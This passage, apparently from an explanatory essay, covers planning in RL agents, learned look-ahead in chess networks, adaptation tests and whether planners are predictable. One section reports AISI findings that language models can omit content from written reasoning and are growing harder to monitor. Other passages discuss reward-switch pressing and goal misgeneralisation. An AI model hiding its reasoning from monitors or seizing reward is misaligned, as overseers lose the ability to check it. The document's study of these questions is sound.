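In the terms used for algorithms, the weights are a global solution and the directional signals are a local one, which the network builds for a single level and then overwrites. The weights that extend routes also contain part of a model, because they encode which square a box would reach if the agent pushed it. They apply to every square at once, without the agent visiting it. But they do not predict the whole next state or the reward, and no separate planner can query them. Under Moerland and colleagues' definitions, the training algorithm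 is still model-free, although the network it produced does something much like planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network. All of these tasks take place on a small grid, which suits a memory with the same layout. Researchers don't yet know how often training produces planning in tasks that fit the network's memory less well.

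### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search, like AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Unlike in the Sokoban case, a planner took part in training, because the network learned to imitate the results of tree search. But those results covered only the current move, so the training did not directly teach the network to represent later moves.

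A network can find good chess moves without looking ahead, for instance by recognising that a knight attacks two pieces at once. To make this explanation less likely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that the full network solved and a weaker version could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The sacrifice looks bad to anyone who does not foresee the checkmate.

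The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them. If it looks ahead, information about the rook move is probably stored at h4. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, in which a different move was best, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position. To exclude shallow patterns, they chose alterations that had a large effect on the full network but little effect on the weaker one.

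In a middle layer, patching the destination square of the player's move after next, such as h4, reduced the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13% on average. Patching other squares had much less effect, except for the altered square and the destination of the player's next move.

They then looked for the connection that carries this information to the immediate move. One component of the network often passes information from the later square to the earlier one, here from h4 to g6. Setting that single connection to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, more than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also identified the later move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so it was not solving the puzzles by itself.

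Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along one line of play in some difficult positions. They did not test whether it compares different lines, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. The strength of the look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position, so the network does not seem to apply one general search procedure to every position.

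### When the network finds the right move and plays another

AlphaZero uses a fixed rule to turn the result of its search into a move, but no such rule connects look-ahead inside a network to the network's output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, including some simple checkmates, a middle layer had the right move but the final layer chose a different one.

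Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles to check whether the look-ahead had failed and the middle layer had found the move by luck or by a shallow rule. The later moves were still present in the activations and still affected the probability of the correct first move, although the effects were somewhat smaller.

In most of the network's mistakes, the correct move was a check or capture, often as part of a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, the same edit raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network now failed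 129 puzzles it had solved before.

When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training examples on these positions, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training objective does not explain the errors either. The network had probably never seen such positions and applied a pattern that works elsewhere. A network can therefore contain look-ahead that does not decide its moves, so a wrong move does not show that look-ahead is absent.

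### Must a capable agent contain a model?

These studies each examine a particular network. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have a model, however its designers trained it. Their theorem makes assumptions about both the environment and the agent:

- The environment is an MDP without rewards. The agent sees the whole state, the number of states is finite, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
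- The agent receives a goal and follows a policy for that goal. Goals can consist of many steps, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and can offer alternatives.
- For every goal up to a given length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can estimate the environment's transition probabilities. This is the reverse of planning, which uses a model and a goal to find a policy.

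The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that in the three-state example, leaving L or R takes the agent back to S, and we want to know the probability that going right leads to R. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Go left once, then go right ten times and reach R *at most k* times.
- Go right once, then go right ten more times and reach R *more than k* times in those ten.

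The agent's first action shows which bet it has taken. Since the true probability is 0.8, the chance of reaching R at most seven times in ten is 32%, and the chance of reaching it at most eight times is 62%. An optimal agent therefore starts by going right when k is 7 and left when k is 8. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8.

An imperfect agent can choose wrongly only when the two bets have similar chances of success. With δ = 0.1, it must make the same choices as the optimal agent here. With δ = 0.4, it might choose wrongly, but only at k = 8, where 38% is just over 0.6 times 62%. If it did, the estimate would be 0.9. With n attempts instead of ten and a fixed δ, the error is at most of order √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability, so agents that can handle longer goals reveal a more accurate model. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers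 all the probabilities.

The theorem depends on the variety of goals. If the agent's only goal were to reach R, it would go right whether the probability was 0.8 or 0.6, so we could not tell from its behaviour which it was. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about the Sokoban agent, which has only one kind of goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and may choose actions at random.

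The theorem is about the information in a policy, not how the agent computes its actions. For example, a table could list the right first action for each k from 0 to 9. Anyone could recover the 0.8 from this table by finding where the action changes, but an agent using it only looks up an entry. An agent with a larger table covering every goal in the theorem would satisfy all the assumptions without planning. Such a table would be impossibly large for most environments, as Ginsberg argued about universal plans, so a real agent with such broad abilities would need a more compact method. That makes internal planning more plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

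The theorem also does not show that the model is in a convenient form. The probabilities may be spread across the whole policy, with no component that predicts the next state. To find out whether an agent uses a model to plan, researchers still have to look inside the agent, as they did with Sokoban and chess.

### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text has the main features of a local solution: the model produces it for one problem, uses it to choose what to write next, and normally does not keep it for later problems. The weights, which the model uses for every problem, stay the same. If the model tries a substitution in an equation, reaches a contradiction and writes that the substitution fails, that note does the same job as a low value in a search tree.

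Writing down intermediate results also lets a language model do more steps of computation in sequence. A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do before producing the next token, but it can continue from a result it has already written. The Sokoban agent similarly gained time to compute by walking in circles, although it kept its intermediate results in its internal memory.

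The comparison with a search tree has limits. The text may consider only one line of argument, and it need not assign values. The answer also need not follow from the text, whereas AlphaZero chooses its move from its visit counts. Sandmann and colleagues nevertheless describe reasoning models as searching over possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning as then training the model on the successful ones. In that respect, the training resembles expert iteration.

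*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that language models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The institute's researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

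This result has two possible explanations, and both may be true. The model may build a temporary local solution in its activations, as the Sokoban network does, and so carry out internally some of the steps that earlier models had to write down. Or training may have stored a better global solution in its weights, with better shortcuts that let the model take fewer steps. Testing final answers cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to find intermediate results in the activations and show that changing them changes the answer.

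When a model does write out its reasoning, the text may leave out part of the computation. AISI also told models to omit particular content from their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they omit content in ordinary use. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

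## How fast does each kind of agent adjust when the goal or the world changes?

Suppose that in the three-state example, the reward for leaving R falls from 10 to 2 and nothing else changes. Going left is still worth 4.5, but going right is now worth much less:

Q∗(S, right) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) = 2.34

A planner that is told the new reward recomputes this value and goes left on its next trip. A Q-learning agent can learn of the change only from its own trips. The table shows its estimates if it starts with the correct values for the old reward, uses a step size of 0.5, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and happens to land in R every time.

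| Trips since the change | Q(R, leave) | Q(S, right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 8.55 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.99 |

The estimate for going right rises on the first trip because the agent updates it when it reaches R, before it leaves and receives the smaller reward. The estimate drops below 4.5 only after the fourth trip, so the agent goes left on the fifth. Trips where the agent slips into L cannot cause the switch by themselves, since they pull the estimate towards 4.5 but never below it.

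Dyna-Q also needs a trip to R to discover the change. But once its model has recorded the reward of 2, it can repeat the updates without going back. Updating R, S, R and S again from the model brings the estimate for going right down to 4.39. With enough planning between trips, Dyna-Q therefore goes left on its second trip.

The planner has an advantage partly because someone told it about the change. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same information. We could put each agent directly in R several times, so that it learns that leaving now gives a reward of 2, and then return it to S. The Q-learner would still go right at first, because its experience in R didn't change its estimate for S. Dyna-Q would go left at once if it had planned before returning to S. Psychologists use nearly the same test on animals.

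### Outcome devaluation

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat gets the lever again, pressing it delivers no food, so the rat cannot relearn the value of pressing during the test. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains, the rat stops pressing if the action is goal-directed but continues if it is habitual.

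According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes a similar pattern when experimenters change the steps that lead to the reward. Moderately trained rats adapt with little difficulty, while overtrained rats carry on as before.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained such results with two systems in the brain. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* summarises their account. A "tree" system builds a model of the task and searches it for the best sequence of steps. A "cache" system stores how much reward each action brings but not where it leads, so it needs less computation but adapts more slowly. They proposed that the more certain system takes control. The tree system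 makes better use of limited experience, so it is in control early in training, and the cache system takes over once long training has made its estimates reliable.

Later evidence complicates this account. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that overtrained rats ignore devaluation only when the test withholds the food. It also warns that an animal with brain damage may fail the test because its recall of what it learned is less accurate, rather than because it has formed a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* reports that five attempts to create habits in people by overtraining failed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) adds that some researchers now attribute habits to repetition itself and question whether they correspond to model-free RL. An animal that keeps pressing has not acted on the food's new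 value, but we can't infer from this alone what its brain has stored.

### The successor representation

An agent can also store something between a model and a table of values. The *successor representation* records how often the agent expects to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. After going right from S, the expected discounted number of visits is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for R and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for L. Multiplying these by the rewards for leaving R and L gives the value of going right:

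0.72 × 10 + 0.18 × 5 = 8.1

When the reward at R falls to 2, the agent replaces the 10 with 2 and gets 2.34. It switches to going left as quickly as the planner does, without simulating anything.

This works because the visit counts do not depend on the rewards. A change in the dynamics, however, can make them outdated. For example, L and R might each lead to a further room, with the larger reward in the room beyond R. If someone swaps the two passages and the agent discovers this while in L and R, without passing through S, its counts for S stay the same. From S, it still goes right and ends up in the worse room. The counts also reflect the agent's old policy in later states, so the agent can choose badly if a new reward calls for different actions there.

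*Predictive representations* describes an experiment that distinguishes these cases in people. Participants learned a two-step task, saw either the rewards or the transitions change in its second step, and then chose again at the start. A purely model-based learner would adjust equally well to both changes. People adjusted to both, but better to changed rewards, which suggests that they combine a successor representation with some planning.

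Researchers have extended the idea to large problems. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes agents that learn from data without rewards and store predictions of future visits for many policies. Given a reward, these agents produce an approximately optimal policy without further learning or planning. Bobrin and Zisman (2025) showed in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that a leading method of this kind fails when the dynamics vary, because its policies for different dynamics interfere with each other. They added a component that infers the current dynamics from experience and achieved up to twice the returns of the methods they compared it with.

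### Testing deep RL agents

Neuroscience experiments that detect model-based behaviour in people and animals inspired a test for artificial agents called *Local Change Adaptation* (LoCA), which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2, and the test has three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and learns to head for T1 from most places.
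2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave until the episode ends.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, and the researchers measure how long it takes to head reliably for T2 from the middle.

The *LoCA regret* is the number of training steps in the third phase, with each step weighted by the share of test runs that fail at that point. An agent that failed every test for 10,000 steps and then passed them all would have a regret of 10,000. An agent that had worked out the new policy in the second phase would have a regret of zero. The table shows results on a grid of 100 squares.

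| Method | LoCA regret |
| --- | --- |
| Learned model, full value iteration at each step | 0 |
| Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), which is model-free but passes rewards back over many steps | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 39,520 |

The agent with value iteration still had zero regret when its model learned at a tenth of the speed, so the test measures how well an agent uses what it knows, not how fast it learns. A model that predicted five steps ahead under the agent's usual behaviour helped it learn a single task faster than a one-step model did, but raised its LoCA regret from 1,680 to 34,770 because the model's predictions for distant states were still based on the agent heading for T1.

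Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on a version of MountainCar with two goals. Its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero adapted faster but still needed retraining, even though the task is simpler than the Atari games on which it had set records.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). An agent passes if it acts almost optimally from all starting points by the end of the second phase, when it has seen the new reward only from inside the zone. They tested two agents on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. PlaNet plans with a learned model at every step, while DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, trains a stored policy inside its model. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt.

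The cause was the replay buffers that supplied the models' training data. If a buffer kept all the data from the first phase, the old rewards of 4 at T1 outweighed many of the new rewards of 1, and the model overestimated the reward at T1. If the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed, the model learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rest of the environment, including T2.

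Wan and colleagues found two further causes in small table-based agents. One agent updated only the value of its current state, so states outside the zone kept their old values. They believe this partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero also updates its values only along the paths it has taken. The other agent's model predicted two steps ahead under the agent's old policy. After the change, both model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while model-free Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1.

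### Which old data should an agent forget?

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran et al., 2023) solved the buffer problem by changing which transitions the agent deletes. When a new transition arrives and the buffer already holds enough from nearby states, the agent deletes the oldest of those. New experience at T1 then replaces old experience there, while the data about T2 stays in the buffer. A network trained on random exploration judges which states are close by how easily the agent can get from one to another.

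With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed. DreamerV2's predictions show why. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted a value of about 2.5 for T1, more than the 2 it could get at T2, so heading for T1 was the right choice according to its model. With local forgetting, that prediction fell to about 1. On MountainCar, the new buffer needed about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one.

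In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made agents adapt even faster by giving each region of the environment its own data and reward predictor. When a reward looks wrong for its region, the agent clears that region's data and retrains only that predictor. Their agents also passed versions of the test with noisy rewards and a zone that became slippery. However, all these tasks are small, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cautions that LoCA's local reward change tests only a small part of what an agent needs in a changing world.

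Whether to keep old data also matters when the dynamics change. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then doubled gravity. The agent could detect the change within 200 to 1,000 frames from a jump in its prediction errors. From 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change, an agent that kept all its data had an average return of 256, while one that cut its buffer to the newest 10,000 transitions had 459. But when gravity increased by only 50%, keeping the old data was better, with a return of about 900 compared with 716.

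The old data can also become useful again. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) compared several buffers on the same robot. The table gives average returns over the 90,000 frames after each change.

| Change | Keep everything | Keep the newest 10,000 | Keep a diverse selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All motors lose half their strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
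| One motor fails | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength alternates | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after large, permanent changes and hurt when the old conditions returned. It made almost no difference to TD-MPC2 after a motor failure, because TD-MPC2 still achieved a return of nearly 800 when it kept all its old data. Its lookahead may have helped, but TD-MPC2 differs from DreamerV3 in too many other ways to be sure.

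Other recent methods update the model while the agent is acting. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts its model with one gradient step after each real transition and then replans, which restores much of its performance after changes in appearance or dynamics. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second network to produce small corrections to the model from a few seconds of new data, but the new environment has to belong to a family the designers knew about in advance.

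### Blocked paths and new shortcuts

These methods help only if the agent encounters the change. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* illustrates this with two mazes. In the *blocking maze*, Dyna-Q learns a short path around the right end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, that path closes and a longer one opens on the left. The agent follows its old plan, runs into the obstacle and corrects its model. It receives no reward while it wanders behind the barrier, but eventually finds the new path.

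In the *shortcut maze*, the agent first learns a long path around the left end. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opens on the right and the long one stays open. Dyna-Q did not find the shortcut in the next 3,000 steps. The old path still worked as predicted, so nothing contradicted the model. More planning made the agent less likely to find the shortcut, because it strengthened the agent's preference for the old path. Occasional random actions didn't help much, since the agent would have needed many of them in a row to reach the opening.

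A variant, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. During planning, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for each action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. The bonus grows until the agent tries the action again. In the three-state example, an agent without the bonus that has switched to going left would never notice if the reward at R returned to 10. With κ = 0.1 and thorough planning, Dyna-Q+ would try going right again after roughly 200 steps. The drawback is that it keeps retrying actions even when nothing has changed.

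An agent's speed of adaptation also depends on how soon it can see a change. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) compares three planners in a maze where a gate closes on the planned route. One never updated its map, kept heading for the gate and failed. Another recovered once it could see the closed gate. The third, which received full information about the maze, abandoned the route almost immediately. All three performed about equally well when the maze stayed the same.

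### Old estimates can mislead a correct planner

An agent can store its solution and still adapt quickly. Value iteration stores a value for every state, yet it had zero regret on LoCA because it recomputed every value from an accurate model. PlaNet failed because its model was wrong, even though it stores no policy or value function and replans at every step. An agent that adapts by planning therefore needs an accurate model, at least of the parts that affect its decision.

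An agent may adjust poorly even with a perfect model of the changed world. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with one opening. They then moved the openings and gave the search an exact model of the new maze, but left the network unchanged. When both openings had moved to the opposite side, the standard agent did badly, and more search hardly helped.

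The network still gave high values to squares near the old openings. Walking into a wall carries no penalty in this maze, so the search could lower these values only through discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, a simulated path that bumps into the wall 14 times still keeps about half of its estimated value. The search used its simulations on these bumps and never explored past them. Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search to follow the highest estimates more closely, keep its tree between moves, and never return to a state already on the current path. The agent then crossed the maze almost optimally, even with few simulations. Without the ban on repeated states, it almost always failed.

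A stored policy can be out of date in the same way. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on a sequence of tasks and kept all their past data. The world model still predicted the rewards of earlier tasks correctly, but the policy could no longer perform them. Reinforcement learning inside the world model did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs. The skill returned in all three when the policy was trained to imitate simulated trajectories that the world model rated highly, with no new real experience.

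An agent therefore adapts quickly when it uses an accurate model to recompute every estimate on which its next decision depends. Stored estimates slow it down only where it keeps relying on them without recomputing them. An agent that uses the successor representation is a partial exception, because it needs no search when only the rewards change, but it must recompute its visit counts when the dynamics change.

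When there is too little time for a full search, old estimates may still be better than none. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, choose the action with the highest value of

α × (old estimate) + (1 − α) × (estimate from a new search)

where α is between 0 and 1. With limited search time, this beat both AlphaZero and search alone in their tests. They also proved a limit on how far the old values can be from the new ones, but it is loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1, and transition probabilities for each action that change by a total of 0.1, the values could differ by up to 9, when no value can exceed 10. The choice of α therefore matters a good deal. After the reward change in the three-state example, an agent with a perfect search would go left only if α were below 0.375.

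## Is a planner or a stored policy easier to predict?

A planner may change its behavior when it learns that the reward has changed, while a stored policy stays the same until further training changes it. This may make stored policies easier to predict, as some AI safety researchers argue. Others think planners are easier to predict, because people can read a planner's objective and check its plans before it acts. The two sides are often talking about different kinds of prediction.

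### Three kinds of prediction

An observer might want to predict an agent's next action, the outcome of its behaviour, or what it will do in a situation unlike any it has met.

A stored policy's next action is simple to predict in principle. An observer with a copy of the network can feed it the current state and read off the action, or the probabilities if the policy is random. To predict a planner's next action, the observer needs the model, the objective, the search budget and any stored estimates, and then has to repeat the search. The budget alone can change the action. In state W, for example, the agent with a stored estimate of 4 quit when it looked one step ahead and stayed when it looked two steps ahead.

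An observer can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. A club player can safely predict that AlphaZero will beat an amateur, but cannot predict all of its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as AlphaZero. Predicting the win requires only knowing the program's objective and having evidence that the program is good at achieving it. The same reasoning applies to a strong stored policy, such as the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

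When something changes, such as the reward, someone who knows only the agents' past behavior will correctly predict what an unchanged stored policy does but may mispredict a planner. If they also know the planner's objective and updated model, they can predict both.

| To predict | For a planner, the observer needs | For a stored policy, the observer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next action | Model, objective, search budget and stored estimates, and time to repeat the search | A copy of the stored function |
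| The outcome | The objective, and evidence that the model and search are good enough | Evidence of what the policy achieves in similar situations |
| Behaviour in a new situation | Whether the model and objective still hold there | The training data, and how the function extends beyond them |

Ordinary and explicit MPC move the cart in exactly the same way, so searching does not in itself make behaviour less predictable. Any general difference in predictability between planners and stored policies must come from problems too large to solve exactly.

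### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that planners are the less predictable kind. Millidge calls planning *direct optimisation*, because the agent computes an answer for the state at hand:

a = argmaxₐ J(s, a)

This is the action for which the objective J, such as the expected return, is largest. *Amortised optimisation* instead starts with many solved examples, each a state s with a good action a∗, and trains a function f with weights w to minimise the average of

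L(a∗, f(s, w))

where L measures how far the function's output is from the good action. The agent then acts by computing f once. The name comes from spreading a large initial cost over many later uses. RL agents usually have no list of good actions, so model-free methods use substitutes such as Bellman backups.

In Millidge's argument, extra computation lets a tree search look further ahead, so it may find an action unlike any it has chosen before. Only the available computation limits how far its actions can differ from its past behaviour. More computation instead brings an amortised optimiser closer to the distribution of solutions in its training data. If dangerous behaviour is very unlikely under that distribution, better training should make the agent safer. The main risk is then that the network misgeneralises and makes such behaviour likely in some new situation.

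Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on 50-millisecond Stockfish evaluations, so even perfect training would only teach it to reproduce those evaluations. But Stockfish itself, given an hour, may reject a move that it first rated highly.

Millidge suggests that developers could, in theory, characterise an amortised agent's behaviour outside its training data before they deploy it, because neural networks follow scaling laws, which means that their average error falls in a regular way as data and computation grow. Millidge also concludes that the safety of a direct optimiser depends almost entirely on its objective, because the search will find whatever scores highest. With an amortised agent, designers can also shape behaviour through the training data. Millidge tentatively expects advanced AI to combine the two approaches and rely mostly on the amortised part.

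The claim about planners is true only while the search is incomplete. In the three-state example, a full search takes five terms, after which further computation changes nothing. In Go the search is never complete, so extra time can always change the move. The claim about stored policies is supported by an argument but no experiments, and it has drawn several objections.

### Do stored policies stay close to their training data?

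Scaling laws describe average error on data like the training data, so they cannot distinguish two policies that have the same average error but fail in different situations. Suppose each policy chooses wrongly in one training situation in a thousand. The first errs at random, while the second always errs in one rare type of situation and nowhere else. If that type makes up half of all situations after deployment, the first policy still errs one time in a thousand, but the second errs half the time. More data may well make such failures rarer, but nobody can list every new situation in advance and check how the policy handles it.

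Staying close to the training data is also less reassuring when the agent generates the data itself. AlphaZero's network learned from moves found by its own search, and QZero discovered strong moves in self-play without any search. With enough exploration, the data will include whatever strange strategies earn a high return, and the policy will learn them. Checking the data for unwanted strategies could take as much work as checking a planner's search.

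A stored policy may also search internally. Millidge acknowledges this but thinks a fixed number of layers, with no loops, makes powerful internal search difficult. Leela's chess network has a fixed number of layers, yet Jenner and colleagues found that it looks ahead in some positions. That is far from a powerful general search, but it means an observer cannot rule out planning from a network's design alone.

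Most strong planners contain stored estimates, and developers can often choose how much to store. For example, developers with a program that scores answers can have a language model write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one (direct optimisation), or they can train the model to write high-scoring answers (amortised optimisation). Both methods favour answers that the program scores too highly.

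### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Millidge's distinction also matters in a dispute about what RL agents want. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not what model-free agents generally end up pursuing. In REINFORCE, the update after taking action a in state s is

w ← w + α G ∇log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed. The return affects how far each update moves the weights. The finished policy maps states to actions, and it need not represent reward at all.

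Suppose the agent in the three-state example could also press a switch at S that ends the run and records a reward of 100. An agent that has never pressed the switch gets no update in favour of pressing it, however large the reward. A planner whose model includes the switch compares 100 with 8.1 and presses the switch on the first run. Turner gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led the agent to the rubbish, which had nothing to do with the button.

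One reply is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as clearing up rubbish. Another reply is that the agent might press the switch by accident while exploring. It would then get a return of 100, compared with 9 for a trip to R, and the update would strongly favour pressing it again. Turner proposes keeping such a switch out of reach until the agent can foresee how pressing it would affect its training.

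Turner has since added a qualification about language models. They learn about reward from their pretraining text, so RL may strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now says experiments will have to settle the matter.

The original argument covered methods like REINFORCE and PPO, and Turner accepts that some planners do optimise reward. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation that plans over every computable environment. Another is a tree search that runs to the end of the game and scores the actual results. Turner thinks AlphaZero as a whole doesn't optimise reward, because its search relies on the network's estimates and the network plays very well without search. Critics reply that it still plans with the rules of the game and a fixed reward for winning. Turner suggests the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search at run time.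 If we judge by playing strength instead, the answer depends on the game, because search during play helped more in Go than in chess.

The role of reward in the update follows from the algorithm. What the trained network pursues does not, so researchers have to test it.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations that an RL agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, one of the environments tested, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. The researchers contrast this with a capability failure,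 in which the agent's skills break down, for example because the image contrast has changed.

Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end require the same actions in every training level, so an observer could not tell from any number of such levels which goal the agent had learned. Even with all the training data and the correct reward function, the observer would have to test the agent with the coin in a different place.

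*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) stresses that this problem differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it can follow an expert that does so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed the partner and collected penalties.

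Both agents behaved much as they had in training, as Millidge's argument suggests, but an observer could not have known which feature of their past behaviour would persist. The experiments show that stored policies can fail this way, but they don't measure how often. Planning avoids the problem only if the planner has the right objective. A planner that learned its reward function from the same CoinRun levels could equally well have learned to value the end of the level.

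### Objectives and plans that people can read

Yann LeCun thinks safety is a reason to build planners. He won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and is executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026). His 2022 paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, sets out a design called *objective-driven AI*. As LeCun (2023) describes it, a perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. A configurator module sets up the others for each task. LeCun (2024) says such systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

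In the current version of the proposal, LeCun (2026) contrasts agents that map states directly to actions with agents that use a world model to search for actions, "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun puts agents built on language models in the first group and AMI Labs' agents in the second. This division is too strict, because WebDreamer uses a language model as its world model, and reasoning models can compare options in writing.

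A guardrail is a constraint on the states that the planner predicts. Suppose the cart from the earlier example must never go below position 1.5. From 2, it would normally move by −1, but with the guardrail it moves by −0.5 and stays at 1.5. An observer can predict this limit without repeating the optimisation, and it holds even if someone gives the cart a different target. But the guardrail applies only to predicted positions, so if the cart really moves 20% further than the model predicts, it ends up at 1.4. Searching can make such errors more harmful. *Mismatched No More*, by Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

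Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has criticised LeCun's proposal for leaving the hardest part unsolved, which is writing a cost function that would keep a very capable planner safe. A minimum position for a cart is a single number, but there is no comparable formula for "do not harm people". Designers would probably have to train a network to recognise harm, and that network could misgeneralise just as a stored policy can. LeCun's claim of safety by design has therefore not been demonstrated, since nobody has yet built such systems at the intended level of ability.

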